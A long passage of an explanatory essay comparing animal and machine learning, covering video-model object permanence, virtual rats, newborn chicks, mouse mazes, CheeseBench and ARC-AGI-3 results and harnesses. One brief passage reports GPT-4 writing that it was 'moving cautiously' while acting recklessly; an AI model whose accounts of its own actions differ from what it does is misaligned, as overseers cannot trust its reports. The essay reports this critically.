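To check the method against known answers, one group of the researchers invented 30 artificial test-takers with different strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on a newer set of object permanence tests. A second group, which didn't know the answers, described about 75 percent of them correctly. It did especially well with test-takers that had object permanence but some other weakness, such as poor steering. But the method failed to identify the "fraudsters" that used shortcuts, including going to where the food was last visible.

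More statistics alone can't fix that, because no analysis can distinguish a shortcut from real object permanence if both produce the same result on every test. The battery has to include tests where their results differ. The method also needs many results to estimate several abilities at once, but the LLM study produced only 12 attempts per level for each model.

### Object permanence in the models of 2026

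Researchers can avoid steering by examining a model's predictions instead. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) did this with V-JEPA 2, the video model whose training was inspired by LeCun's approach. They made short videos of a ball moving across a textured background and hid the strip it was traveling along. The model had to predict a representation of the hidden strip. They compared its prediction with the representations of two possible worlds, which were identical except that the ball was still there in one and had vanished in the other.

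Just after the ball went out of sight, one version of V-JEPA 2 made predictions closer to the world with the ball than to the one without it in 92 percent of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, it did so in none. Larger and smaller versions also stopped predicting the ball within 0.3 seconds. The model did better with a ball that had stopped before it was hidden, but still predicted it in only 41 percent of scenes on average. Copying the last visible frame would have preserved the ball in 97 to 98 percent. When a box closed over the ball and carried it along, the model didn't predict the ball at all.

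A faint trace of the ball remained in the predictions, and the test conditions also affected the result. When the researchers hid 90 percent of the rest of the picture, as in the model's original training, one of the three versions kept the moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds. But infants can represent hidden objects by three and a half months, according to work cited in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

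The failure is a problem for LeCun's argument that predicting representations is the way to animal-like understanding. Cosmos, a video model that predicts the next token, kept track of a stationary hidden ball for more than two seconds, though it lost track of a ball that a moving box carried away. However, Xie and Alanwar found that after more training with different hidden regions, V-JEPA-type models could keep track of a hidden moving object for over a second, even in real video. The weakness therefore seems to come from the model's training rather than the whole approach.

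Brief training on scenes with boxes had an even larger effect. After 3,000 steps, the model predicted that the ball would be in the box in every test scene, up from 5 percent. It also correctly predicted an empty box when the box had never held a ball or when the ball had left the picture just as the box closed. But the training may have taught the model a rule about boxes rather than the general principle that hidden things persist.

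The same training raised the model's score on IntPhys, a standard test of whether models can tell possible events from impossible ones, from 84.2 to 93.3 percent, but training without any boxes raised it just as much. A high score on a benchmark built around hidden objects therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has object permanence, and neither does passing one Animal-AI test.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 video generators on object permanence and solidity, the fact that solid things don't pass through each other. In one of their 150 kinds of scene, two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places, and the model has to generate video of what happens next. The researchers also trained their own model on 1.5 million clips of these kinds of scene. It came third when people compared the videos in pairs without knowing which model had made them. But the ranking doesn't show how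 often even the best model was right. And because the researchers' model was tested on the same kinds of scene it was trained on, its result is better evidence of skill than of adaptation.

Models that also handle language show a similar gap between understanding and acting. According to *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), from the company DeepCybo, a model with only 8 billion weights averaged 72.5 on 28 tests of understanding physical settings, about the same as GPT-6 Astra. But *DeepPHY* (2025) tested models on interactive physics problems and found that they could describe physical events much better than they could use that knowledge to predict and control them. *PhysVista* (2026) found that newer models were good at recognizing what a video showed but weaker at reasoning about its physics.

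Letting a model act may not be enough to close the gap. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, expected models to learn more general physical rules by interacting with a simulated world. They used reinforcement learning to train models that take in images and text. The models got better at the task they practiced but didn't reliably improve at related tasks, even ones that looked similar and relied on the same physics. Models trained without interaction had the same problem.

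This is evidence against the simplest explanation of the kitten's advantage, that kittens learn by acting while a video model only watches. Much longer or more varied interaction might still help, since a kitten practices far more than one task.

### The embodied Turing test

Animal-AI's creature is a ball with no legs, so it can't show whether a program could climb a shelf or build a nest. The embodied Turing test that Zador and colleagues proposed includes the body. In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, a machine passes if a judge who talks with it can't tell it from a person. In the embodied version, a robot or simulated animal has to pass for a real animal. The tasks depend on the species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

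Zador and colleagues suggest starting with worms and flies, then moving to fish, rodents and primates. They expect that a system that faithfully reproduces one species' behavior would be fairly easy to adapt to another, because almost all animals share basic skills such as moving toward food and away from danger. In 2022 they wrote that no AI system was close to passing their test.

As a measure of versatility, the test is too strict in one way. A robot that built excellent dams with a crane would fail because beavers don't use cranes, even if it could cope with any river. The test could also be too lenient, because if the judge only watches ordinary behavior in a familiar place, a good imitation could pass without being able to solve a new problem. A fair version would have to include situations that were absent from the machine's training and that its developers didn't anticipate, like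 the secret tests in Animal-AI.

### Virtual rats

Simulated rodents are among the closest attempts so far. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) describes how they developed. In 2019, Merel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a virtual rat that solved several tasks but did not move like a real one. By 2024, Aldarondo and colleagues had trained one to copy the recorded movements of real rats. It could only imitate, but activity inside its network matched activity in two regions of the rats' brains, the motor cortex and the dorsolateral striatum.

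The 2026 system, called SCAMPER, can also use what it has learned by imitation to pursue goals. Its training has four stages:

1. One network learns to reproduce an hour of recordings of a real rat in an open arena.
2. A second system learns to produce the same movements from a compact code, and also learns which codes usually continue the current movement.
3. Another network learns how the rat switches between activities, such as from walking to rearing up. Sampling from this network makes the virtual rat wander around in a natural way.
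4. Reinforcement learning trains a controller for a particular task. At each moment the controller either steers the rat toward its goal or lets it wander.

The recordings contained no trotting or galloping, but SCAMPER learned both when its developers rewarded it for going faster. Across 18 measurements of gait, its walk differed from the average for real rats by 0.59 standard deviations (a measure of how much the real rats' strides vary). The difference was 1.19 for trotting and 1.91 for galloping, so a careful observer could probably still tell its gallop from a real one. SCAMPER also learned to rear up and hold its head at a target height. In another task, it had to follow the scent of treats scattered around an arena to find them. The full system could find treats that were far away, but earlier systems and a version that couldn't wander could not.

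Producing a new gait is a form of generalization, though a narrow one. But SCAMPER needed separate reinforcement learning for each task, and even a separate controller for each target speed. A real rat can slow down, sniff at something and run away without retraining.

The virtual rat is also blind and deaf. The simulator gives it the direction in which the scent gets stronger, so it doesn't have to make sense of smells. Motors turn its joints, whereas a real rat has to control muscles. Its recordings show only walking, rearing, grooming and sitting still.

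Realistic movement therefore leaves most of a rat's versatility untested. SCAMPER has not had to infer where hidden food must be, take a detour around a barrier or remember a route from the day before. It could move exactly like a rat in an empty arena and still be unable to cope in an unfamiliar attic. Giving it vision and secret tests like those in Animal-AI would measure its versatility much better. Even then, a good score wouldn't show that it learns as efficiently as a rat unless both had similar experience beforehand.

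## Chicks, mice and machines given matching experience or tasks

The most direct way to give an animal and a machine similar experience is to start when the animal first sees light. Newborn chicks are well suited to this because they can walk on their first day and can grow up alone in a chamber where experimenters control everything they see. A program can then learn from almost the same views. Animal-AI did not match experience in this way, since the children who played it had years of experience that the programs lacked.

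### A week with one object

In a 2013 experiment, Justin Wood, now at Indiana University, hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks at this age imprint on something they see, becoming attached to it and staying close to it. In the second week, one screen showed the chick's object, usually from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and color. A chick passed a trial if it spent more time near its own object.

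The chicks recognized their object from all 11 new ranges of angles, even though turning one of these objects can change its image more than swapping it for the other object does. A chick that only compared images would therefore often have gone to the wrong screen.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, gave neural networks the same problem. They copied the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual creature around inside it and recorded what it would see. This produced 80,000 small images for each of the four versions of the chamber (two objects, each seen from the front or the side). They used the images to train vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into squares and learn how the squares relate. Most researchers expect vision transformers to need more data than convolutional networks, because convolutional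 networks have a built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together.

The training images had no labels. Instead, the network learned to give similar representations to images that came within 300 milliseconds of each other, and different ones to the rest. For each image, training reduced this error:

error = −log [(e^(2s₁) + e^(2s₂)) / Σ e^(2s)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the similarities between the image's representation and those of the next two images, and the sum runs over the similarity s between the image's representation and that of every other image in the batch. The error is small only if the next two images' representations are much more similar to the image's than the others. Since an object rarely turns into another within a third of a second, the network learns which different-looking views show the same object.

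All four sizes of network did at least as well as the chicks, although the smallest, with a single layer, did worse than the others. Accuracy improved as the number of training images rose from 0 to 1,250, 10,000 and then 80,000, and the larger networks needed no more images than the smaller ones. A convolutional network beat the vision transformer by 7.3 percent, so its built-in assumption may have helped, but it wasn't necessary for matching the chicks.

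For this skill, then, networks don't need far more data than animals. An animal that walks around one object sees it from thousands of slightly different positions. Pandey, Wood and Wood suggest that such a continuous stream of views is rich data, even when it shows only one object. People believe networks need far more data partly because they compare an animal that has seen few objects with a network trained on millions of unrelated photographs, without counting the animal's many views of each object.

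The networks were more efficient than the chicks if one counts distinct images, but less efficient if one counts learning steps. At ten images per second, the networks' 80,000 images amount to a little over two hours of looking. If a chick's brain learns from a new image every tenth of a second and the chick sleeps half the time, it gets about 430,000 images on its first day. But the networks went through their images 100 times, for a total of 8 million learning steps, while the chick would have had about 3 million in the whole week. The researchers controlled what the chicks and networks could see but didn't try to match the number of samples.

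The networks were also tested differently from the chicks. The researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its representations, using labeled images of both objects. In the main version, the classifier learned from 11 ranges of angles and was tested on a twelfth. The chicks received no labels and had never seen the second object. This difference matters less than it might, because the networks still roughly matched the chicks when the classifier learned from a single range of angles, and they did better than chance without any labels.

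### Recognizing an object and walking to it

The networks in that study only learned from images that another program had collected. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) raised 312 programs that could move around in a copy of the same chamber, each for a million steps, and then gave them the chicks' tests. The programs used PPO, the reinforcement learning method behind the best Animal-AI entries, and received rewards only for finding something novel.

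| Measure | Chicks | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Share that imprinted on the object | 100% | 37% |
| Average time near the object instead of a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Share that recognized the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21 percent of the programs consistently went to the unfamiliar object, which usually looked more like the picture they had been trained with. The programs also varied widely, even when they had the same design and were trained in the same chamber, while the chicks were much alike.

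The programs' motivation is a more likely cause of their poor results than a lack of data, since networks that only watched had learned to recognize these objects from views of the same chamber. All of the programs sought novelty, but the test measured whether they preferred what they already knew. For that reason, and because their visual networks were tiny, with two convolutional layers, the 5 percent is weak evidence about what current methods could do with a better-chosen reward. But the result does suggest that much of the chicks' success comes from wanting to stay near the object, which evolution had them do without anyone designing a reward.

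### What the chick learned in the egg

Even a perfect copy of the chamber leaves out what happened before hatching, when waves of activity spread across the chick's retinas. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained vision transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated waves, using settings that match recordings from chicks. Before training, the networks had no particular sensitivity to edges or shapes. Afterward, their early layers responded to edges, while their later layers responded to shapes and drew on larger areas of the image. Newborn animals' visual systems are organized the same way.

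The chicks in the earlier comparison may have had a head start that the networks lacked, which would make the networks' performance more impressive. The finding also complicates Zador's argument that animals are born with most of what they need, because some of what a newborn has may come from learning before birth. Evolution still plays a role, because genes build the retina that produces the waves and so provide the training data, even if they don't specify the result.

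Some of the chick's expectations are hard to explain by any kind of learning. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) tested chicks raised in virtual worlds where hidden objects did not behave as real ones do. It reports that the chicks still solved object permanence tasks, and that an inborn bias hindered them from learning the false rule. A network that learned only from the same views would presumably learn that rule. V-JEPA 2, in contrast, was trained on ordinary video and still lost track of hidden balls.

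*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a visual system gradually fits itself to the patterns in what a newborn sees, by a process as blind as evolution. The theory accounts well for the recognition results, but it has trouble with object permanence. A chick that still expects hidden objects to persist, after seeing a week of evidence to the contrary, didn't get that expectation from its surroundings, and it is hard to see how the chick could have learned it from waves of activity in the retina.

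### What a 10-bit choice means

Experimenters can't fully list an adult mouse's past experiences, so studies of mice usually control the amount of practice at a new problem. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, connected a mouse's cage to a maze of dark tunnels and left the mouse alone overnight. The entrance tunnel forks, and each branch forks again through six levels, making 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. One dead end held a water port that gave one drop at a time, at least 90 seconds apart. Ten thirsty mice had no sign that the maze held water, but all of them found the port within about half an hour.

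The direct route from the entrance to the water passes six junctions, and at each one the mouse can take either of two tunnels or turn back. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A choice among three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the route requires:

6 × log₂ 3 ≈ 9.5 bits

This is the "10-bit choice" in the study's summary. Six choices among three options give 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences, and only one is the direct route.

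The figure slightly overstates the mice's learning, because they rarely turned back at a junction anyway. If we discount turning back, a mouse has to learn only six left-or-right turns, which is 6 bits, the amount needed to pick one dead end out of 64.

The mice began to take the direct route regularly after about ten rewards. In a standard laboratory task, by comparison, a mouse makes a 1-bit choice, turning a small wheel one way or the other depending on where a light appears. A mouse may need 5,000 rewards and several weeks to learn this, without ever getting very good at it. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that mice learn about 1,000 times as many bits per reward in the labyrinth, but their figures for the wheel task imply about 5,000 times as many, or 3,000 if the route counts as 6 bits.

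### How much the mice had really experienced

A mouse in the labyrinth had much more to learn from than its first ten rewards. It made about 2,000 turning decisions an hour, nearly all of them unrewarded, and could learn about the layout from every one. After ten rewards it still made wrong turns at a little over a third of the initial rate, and late in the night about a quarter of the trips to the water still included a detour.

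Mice learn the maze thousands of times faster than the wheel task, even though the maze looks harder, so no single number describes a mouse's sample efficiency. Mice live in burrows, and a maze of tunnels is close to what evolution prepared them for. Their tendencies at junctions, such as alternating between left and right turns, were nearly identical across mice, and Rosenberg and colleagues think they may be innate. A program that kept only four such tendencies and otherwise moved at random explored about 87 percent as efficiently as the mice. A fair comparison of sample efficiency should therefore include tasks that suit neither the animal nor the machine.

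The mice's most impressive learning was finding their way back to the entrance, which involved no water. On their first trip into the maze, most of them went all the way to a dead end and then returned without a wrong turn, often by a route that shared little with the one they had taken in. To check whether experienced mice were just following scent trails to the water, the researchers rotated the maze by 180 degrees, so that any trail would lead to the opposite dead end. Three of four mice went to the correct place on their next visit, and the fourth made one mistake first.

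At least five of the ten thirsty mice also improved in sudden jumps. One found the water after 75 seconds, and after about 35 minutes it abruptly started taking direct routes there from distant parts of the maze. Temporal difference learning, in its simplest form, makes small corrections after each reward, so it wouldn't be expected to produce such a jump. A mouse might well behave this way if it had been building a map and at some point had enough of it to plan with.

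### Machines with a mouse's amount of practice

Claudi, Campagner and Branco (2022), in *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, matched the amount of practice. Mice explored a raised arena where two walkways of different lengths led from one platform to a shelter. After about 11 minutes, during which a mouse made only about four complete trips between the platforms, the researchers frightened it with a sound or a looming shadow. The mice favored the shorter walkway even the first time they were frightened. When the researchers swapped the lengths of the walkways and let the mice explore again, the mice switched their preference to the other walkway.

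The researchers then tested three reinforcement learning programs on a simplified grid version of one arena. One program used Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is from its results and keeps no model of the arena. The other two also learned where each action led. All three learned to reach the shelter when given up to 125,000 steps to explore. The team then made the programs follow the recorded paths of real mice, which averaged 754 steps. After this training, Q-learning failed completely. The two programs with a model reached the shelter after learning from more than half of the 42 recorded paths, and when they did, they took the shorter way over 94 percent of the time.

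To see why a model helps so much, suppose the shelter is 20 steps from the start. The first time a Q-learning program arrives, it learns only that the last step was good. On the next trip, it learns that the step before that was also good, because it leads to a place already rated as good. At that rate, it needs 20 trips to learn that the first step is good, and the mice made about four. A program that stores where each step leads can replay those steps between moves to work out the value of the whole route after one visit.

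This supports one part of LeCun's argument, that animals rely on models of the world. It doesn't prove that mice use one, since Claudi and colleagues point out that a simpler learning rule could also work if it started with the right built-in knowledge, such as a way to use the animal's own movements to judge distance. The programs also had an easier job in some ways, because they received their exact position, which a mouse has to work out, and their developers specified that the shelter was worth reaching.

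A good success rate can also hide large differences in behavior. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) had eight mice cross an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and hit them with puffs of air. They tested a reinforcement learning program with a learned world model in a simulated version. The mice reached the water without being caught in 86 percent of runs, and the program in about 80 percent. But the mice waited at the entrance, kept close to the walls and visited 77 percent of the arena, while the program took short, risky routes and visited 21 percent. The mice avoided the robot after a single puff of air, while the program needed several.

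Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The program gained one point for reaching the goal and lost one for a puff, so a risky shortcut could be worth taking. A mouse seems to care much more about being caught. When the researchers multiplied the penalty by 200 during training and also discouraged the program from entering uncertain situations, the overlap between the places it visited and the places the mice visited rose from 20.9 to 86.1 percent. Engineers could therefore add the caution that mice had from the start, but they had to know what to add.

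Han and colleagues also let GPT-4 control the simulated mouse for a few runs. It wrote that it was "moving cautiously" but went straight in. GPT-4 is old by 2026 standards, but this mismatch is a reason not to judge a system's caution by what it writes.

### New mazes for experienced mice

A mouse that always runs from the same entrance to the same water port could eventually rely on habit. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, prevented this by changing both the start and the goal on every trial. Their maze was a grid of 36 small towers joined by removable walkways. A light came on at a randomly chosen tower, and the mouse got water if it went there. The mice made 59,651 of these journeys.

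The researchers chose layouts in which the shortest route often began by leading away from the goal, so a mouse needed to know the layout and could not simply head for the light. Eight mice learned a series of layouts, starting with one that connected every pair of neighboring towers. On the first complex layout, the mice chose the shortest route only slightly more often than chance on the first day, but did much better on the second. On the next two layouts, they were well above chance from the first day.

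This is closer to versatility than anything in the labyrinth, because the mice had to use what they knew about each layout to reach goals that kept changing. They also seem to have gotten better at learning layouts, although they may just have stopped expecting the direct way to work.

The mice also needed training beforehand to learn, in a small practice maze, that a light meant water. In an earlier group, this took 11 daily sessions, and completed trials rose from about 4 to 73 per session. Machine learning researchers would call this pretraining. A fair comparison would therefore allow a program some previous training on mazes, but would not let it train on millions of them and then compare only the last day.

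### Nine rodent tests as text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) compares performance on tasks with the same logical structure, without trying to match experience. It turns nine classic rodent experiments into maps made of text characters, which show the walls, the open floor and the model's position. The model can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay. The instructions, which are the same for every task, tell the model that it is in a behavioral experiment and should earn as much reward as possible, but not what earns it. The model can send up to eight moves at a time, has access to its last five exchanges, and can keep notes of up to 500 characters.

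Thirteen LLMs were tested. Random moves succeeded 38.0 percent of the time, so an overall score of 50 is less impressive than it sounds. The table shows some overall results beside results for the radial arm maze, a test of working memory in which eight arms lead from a central hub and four contain food. To succeed, the model has to collect all the food, which requires remembering for 20 steps or more which arms it has already visited.

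| System | All nine tasks | Radial arm maze |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 90% |
| Rodent reference | 78.9% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open-weight model | 68.0% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% | 0% |

In the other working-memory task, the model sees a symbol, waits, and is then rewarded for choosing a different one. Rodents get about 80 percent on this. Opus 4.7 must have done reasonably well too, because its overall score and its radial arm maze result imply that it averaged at least 90 percent on the seven tasks other than that maze and the shuttle box, a task on which the leading companies' models did badly.

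Bugaud rightly concludes that the transformer architecture doesn't prevent a model from keeping track of places it has visited, because Opus 4.7 did so with the same notes and instructions as the models that failed. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement within the Qwen family, where the models with 32 and 72 billion weights did no better than the one with 7 billion. Bugaud suspects that the leading companies' further training matters more, but their models also differ from the open-weight ones in many other ways.

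In the shuttle box, a signal warns that something unpleasant is coming, and the animal can avoid it by moving to the other half of the box. Rats do this about 70 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-32B managed 95 percent, and a simple Q-learning program that scored zero in the mazes managed 100 percent. Most of the leading companies' models scored between 10 and 40 percent, and the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 60. Bugaud suggests that these models may be too cautious about acting early on. So Opus 4.7 didn't match the rodents on every task, even in text, although its average was higher than theirs.

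### Why the rodent comparison is loose

No rodent took these nine tests in the form the models did. Bugaud estimated the rodents' success rates from published learning curves, which often measured something else, such as how far a mouse swam. The 70 percent for the shuttle box comes from rats that had been exercising on a treadmill, while inactive rats reached about 53 percent. The software's public description, PyPI's *CheeseBench*, gives the same nine percentages but attributes several of them to different experiments. For the symbol task, it places the 80 percent at session 3, whereas Bugaud's paper places it after 30 sessions. As Bugaud says, the rodent figures are best read as rough guides. They favor the rodents in one way, because they describe animals that had finished training, while the models' scores include their first attempts.

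Converting some of the tests to text also removed their main difficulty. In the Morris water maze, a mouse swimming in cloudy water has to find a hidden platform by remembering where the platform is relative to landmarks. The text version marks the platform with a symbol, so a program can succeed every time by looking for a goal symbol and taking the shortest path to it, without any spatial memory. The text version of the star maze also shows its goal.

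The models may also recognize the experiments. Mazes and lever boxes like these have appeared in papers and textbooks for a century, and the instructions mention a behavioral experiment. A model that sees eight corridors around a hub could recall that it should visit each one once, which a rat has to discover. Using recalled knowledge is a legitimate way to reach a goal, but it shows breadth, whereas the tests are supposed to measure adaptation. Bugaud's design doesn't separate the two. Tasks with no published counterpart would, much as Animal-AI's secret tests did.

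The scoring also favors the models. Each model attempted every task with three kinds of map, and its score is the best of the three results: one with a map from above, one with a map centered on itself and one with a map that imitates a first-person view. Most of the leading companies' models had ten attempts per task with each kind of map, so chance alone can raise the best result considerably. If a model's true success rate is 80 percent with every kind of map and its attempts are independent, the best of its three results will average about 90 percent. With only the map from above, scores fall by about 5 to 15 points, which might erase Opus 4.7's 7.8-point lead over the rodent reference.

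Ten attempts also leave a wide margin of error, even without any such selection. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72 percent. The gap between 10 and 100 percent in the radial arm maze is much too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Opus 4.7 and a rat on that task might be due to chance.

Other features of the set-up could make the models look worse than they are. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average ranged from 20 to 57 percent in tests that varied how many moves it sent at once, how much of its history it saw and how the instructions were worded. It did better when it saw only its last exchange than when it saw the last ten. Bugaud therefore treats each score as a measure of the model and its interface together. The rodents' maze scores likewise depend on how thirsty they are and how bright the room is.

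### What disappears when a maze becomes text

CheeseBench provides evidence that some LLMs can work out an unstated goal from rewards and keep track of what they have already tried, both of which a rat needs to do in a radial arm maze. The best models succeeded in text, where walls and corridors are already labeled. If they had failed there, we would have little reason to expect them to do better with a camera and legs.

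But turning a maze into text removes part of the task the animal faced. The mice had to learn the labyrinth's layout from inside, in the dark, by touch, smell and the memory of their own movements. A text description of the same labyrinth from above would provide the complete map, and any search program could easily find a way through it. Text also doesn't test whether a system can squeeze past an obstacle, notice that it has slipped or decide whether to run from a noise.

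Researchers could restore some of what the text removes without building a robot. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026) describes the Mouse vs. AI competition, in which programs search for a target in a three-dimensional scene. They see the scene only through gray images of 86 by 155 pixels, which approximates the resolution of a mouse's eyesight. Researchers could build the labyrinth similarly and let a leading model explore it for one simulated night, with no map and with the water in a randomly chosen dead end. Rosenberg and colleagues recorded every turn their mice took, so researchers could compare the model's wrong turns with the mice's, reward by reward.

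## Agents in unfamiliar games and robots in unfamiliar homes

The models that took CheeseBench may have recognized its mazes from textbooks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test meant to prevent this, made up of 135 newly invented video games that players are told nothing about. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. The AI researcher François Chollet, who cofounded the foundation, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. That is nearly the same as adaptation, so these games come closer than most AI tests to measuring what a cat does in a new house.

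### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and a click on any square. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. They rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things can fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The first level is easy and teaches the player how the game works, and later levels combine several rules.

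Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps the other 110 private, using half to test commercial models and half for a competition. The private games are harder and mostly follow different rules, so practicing on the public ones should help less.

The scoring rewards players for needing few actions. On each level, the score is:

level score = (h / a)²

Here, a is the number of actions the player took, and h is the median for people who completed that level. If h is 10 and a model needed 100 actions, the model scores 1 percent. A model that needs fewer actions than h gets a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more. As an invented example, suppose h is 20 on all five levels of a game, and a model completes only the first three, in 20, 40 and 80 actions. It scores 100, 25 and about 6 percent on those levels and nothing on the other two. With weights of 1 to 5, its score for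 the game is about 11 percent, although it completed three of the five levels.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

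### The bucket game

The public game cd82 shows a bucket and, in the top left corner, a target pattern. One key turns the bucket and another applies paint. The player has to discover both keys, notice that the bucket's direction controls where the paint goes, and guess that the aim is to copy the pattern.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two leading models played such games in spring 2026. In one game, cd82, the player must turn a bucket and then apply paint to match a target. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turns the bucket by its fourth action, and had seen the other key apply paint by its sixth. But it never worked out that it should use them in that order to match the target, and it scored zero. GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for a game about falling sand or flooding an area with color.

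In another game, Opus 4.7 acted on the incorrect hypothesis that a click teleported its character. It still completed the first level in 37 actions, because that level did not require the correct rule. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but the model kept clicking on the targets. Across all the private games used to test commercial models, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent.

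OpenAI found that some of these failures came from the harness, the software connecting the model to the game, rather than from poor understanding. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long records instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The model also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

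### Scores with and without a better memory

ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Neither gives the model hints about the games.

The table shows commercial models' scores on the private games. For the three newer models, the standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the higher scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. GPT-6 Astra's scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both Astra models and Gemini got their highest scores with a provider adapter. The results page doesn't list the harness for Claude Fable 5.2.

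| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the standard harness, which also treats every company's model alike. For a comparison with animals, though, the provider adapter seems fairer, because a mouse in a maze keeps its train of thought from one junction to the next. The adapter also uses features that OpenAI built for general use, so the higher score doesn't depend on anyone having studied the games.

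With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote shorthand notes for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves came next. It still scored 96.7 percent with its reasoning effort set to "none", so remembering what it had worked out mattered far more than thinking longer about each move.

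The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they finished it. The scoring doesn't count computation, so a model can use any amount of it between moves without lowering its score.

### Models that write their own tools

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, gave models more than a memory. The models wrote each game's rules as a program, checked the program against what had happened so far, and used it to try out plans before acting. The program is a world model in LeCun's sense, except that it is readable code instead of a network's representations. The method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games to 95.35 percent. Two Claude models together reached about 99 percent. The stronger one replayed any game on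 which the first scored below 80, and the developers kept the better score.

GPT-6 Astra did something similar when a harness let it run code. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against the game. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent inside NVIDIA's agent system, up from 30 percent by itself.

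Scores on the public games are weak evidence of adaptation, because developers can study those games before they build a harness. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100 percent by replaying human moves. *ARC-AGI-3* also reports that one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The gain seems to have come from human insight into one kind of game, which people built into the harness.

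The competition uses private games and requires programs to run offline. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56 percent, according to Faisal. ARC Prize (2026) describes the team's entry at the halfway stage as a small open-source language model that played by writing and running Python code. Good performance on these games therefore doesn't require the largest models, although Tufa Labs knew what kind of test it was building for.

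### How unfamiliar the games really were

Scores rose from below 1 percent in March to 30 percent in July and nearly 100 percent in September. A skeptic could suspect that developers had trained their models on thousands of similar games. The foundation thinks something like this happened with its two earlier tests. While solving a puzzle from one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's own numbering of colors, though nobody had told it what the numbering was.

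The private games make it harder to succeed this way but don't rule it out. They all share the same grid and few controls, and a model that had played a huge variety of grid games would be better prepared than the people who came to the testing center. Such a model would still be adapting to new rules, but within a familiar kind of world, as the mice in the labyrinth did.

There is some evidence that models could discover hidden rules before they could play these games. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games using short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 percent on the private games in March, averaged 29 steps per level in the text versions, compared with 47 for people. The text versions were only approximate copies, because some of the original puzzles are spatial. But the result suggests that the model had trouble partly with making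 sense of the grid, as well as with remembering what it had learned.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has reached general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. The games also don't change between moves, so a model can spend ten minutes choosing one, whereas a cat in the middle of a jump has to react immediately if the shelf moves.

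### Agents in three-dimensional games

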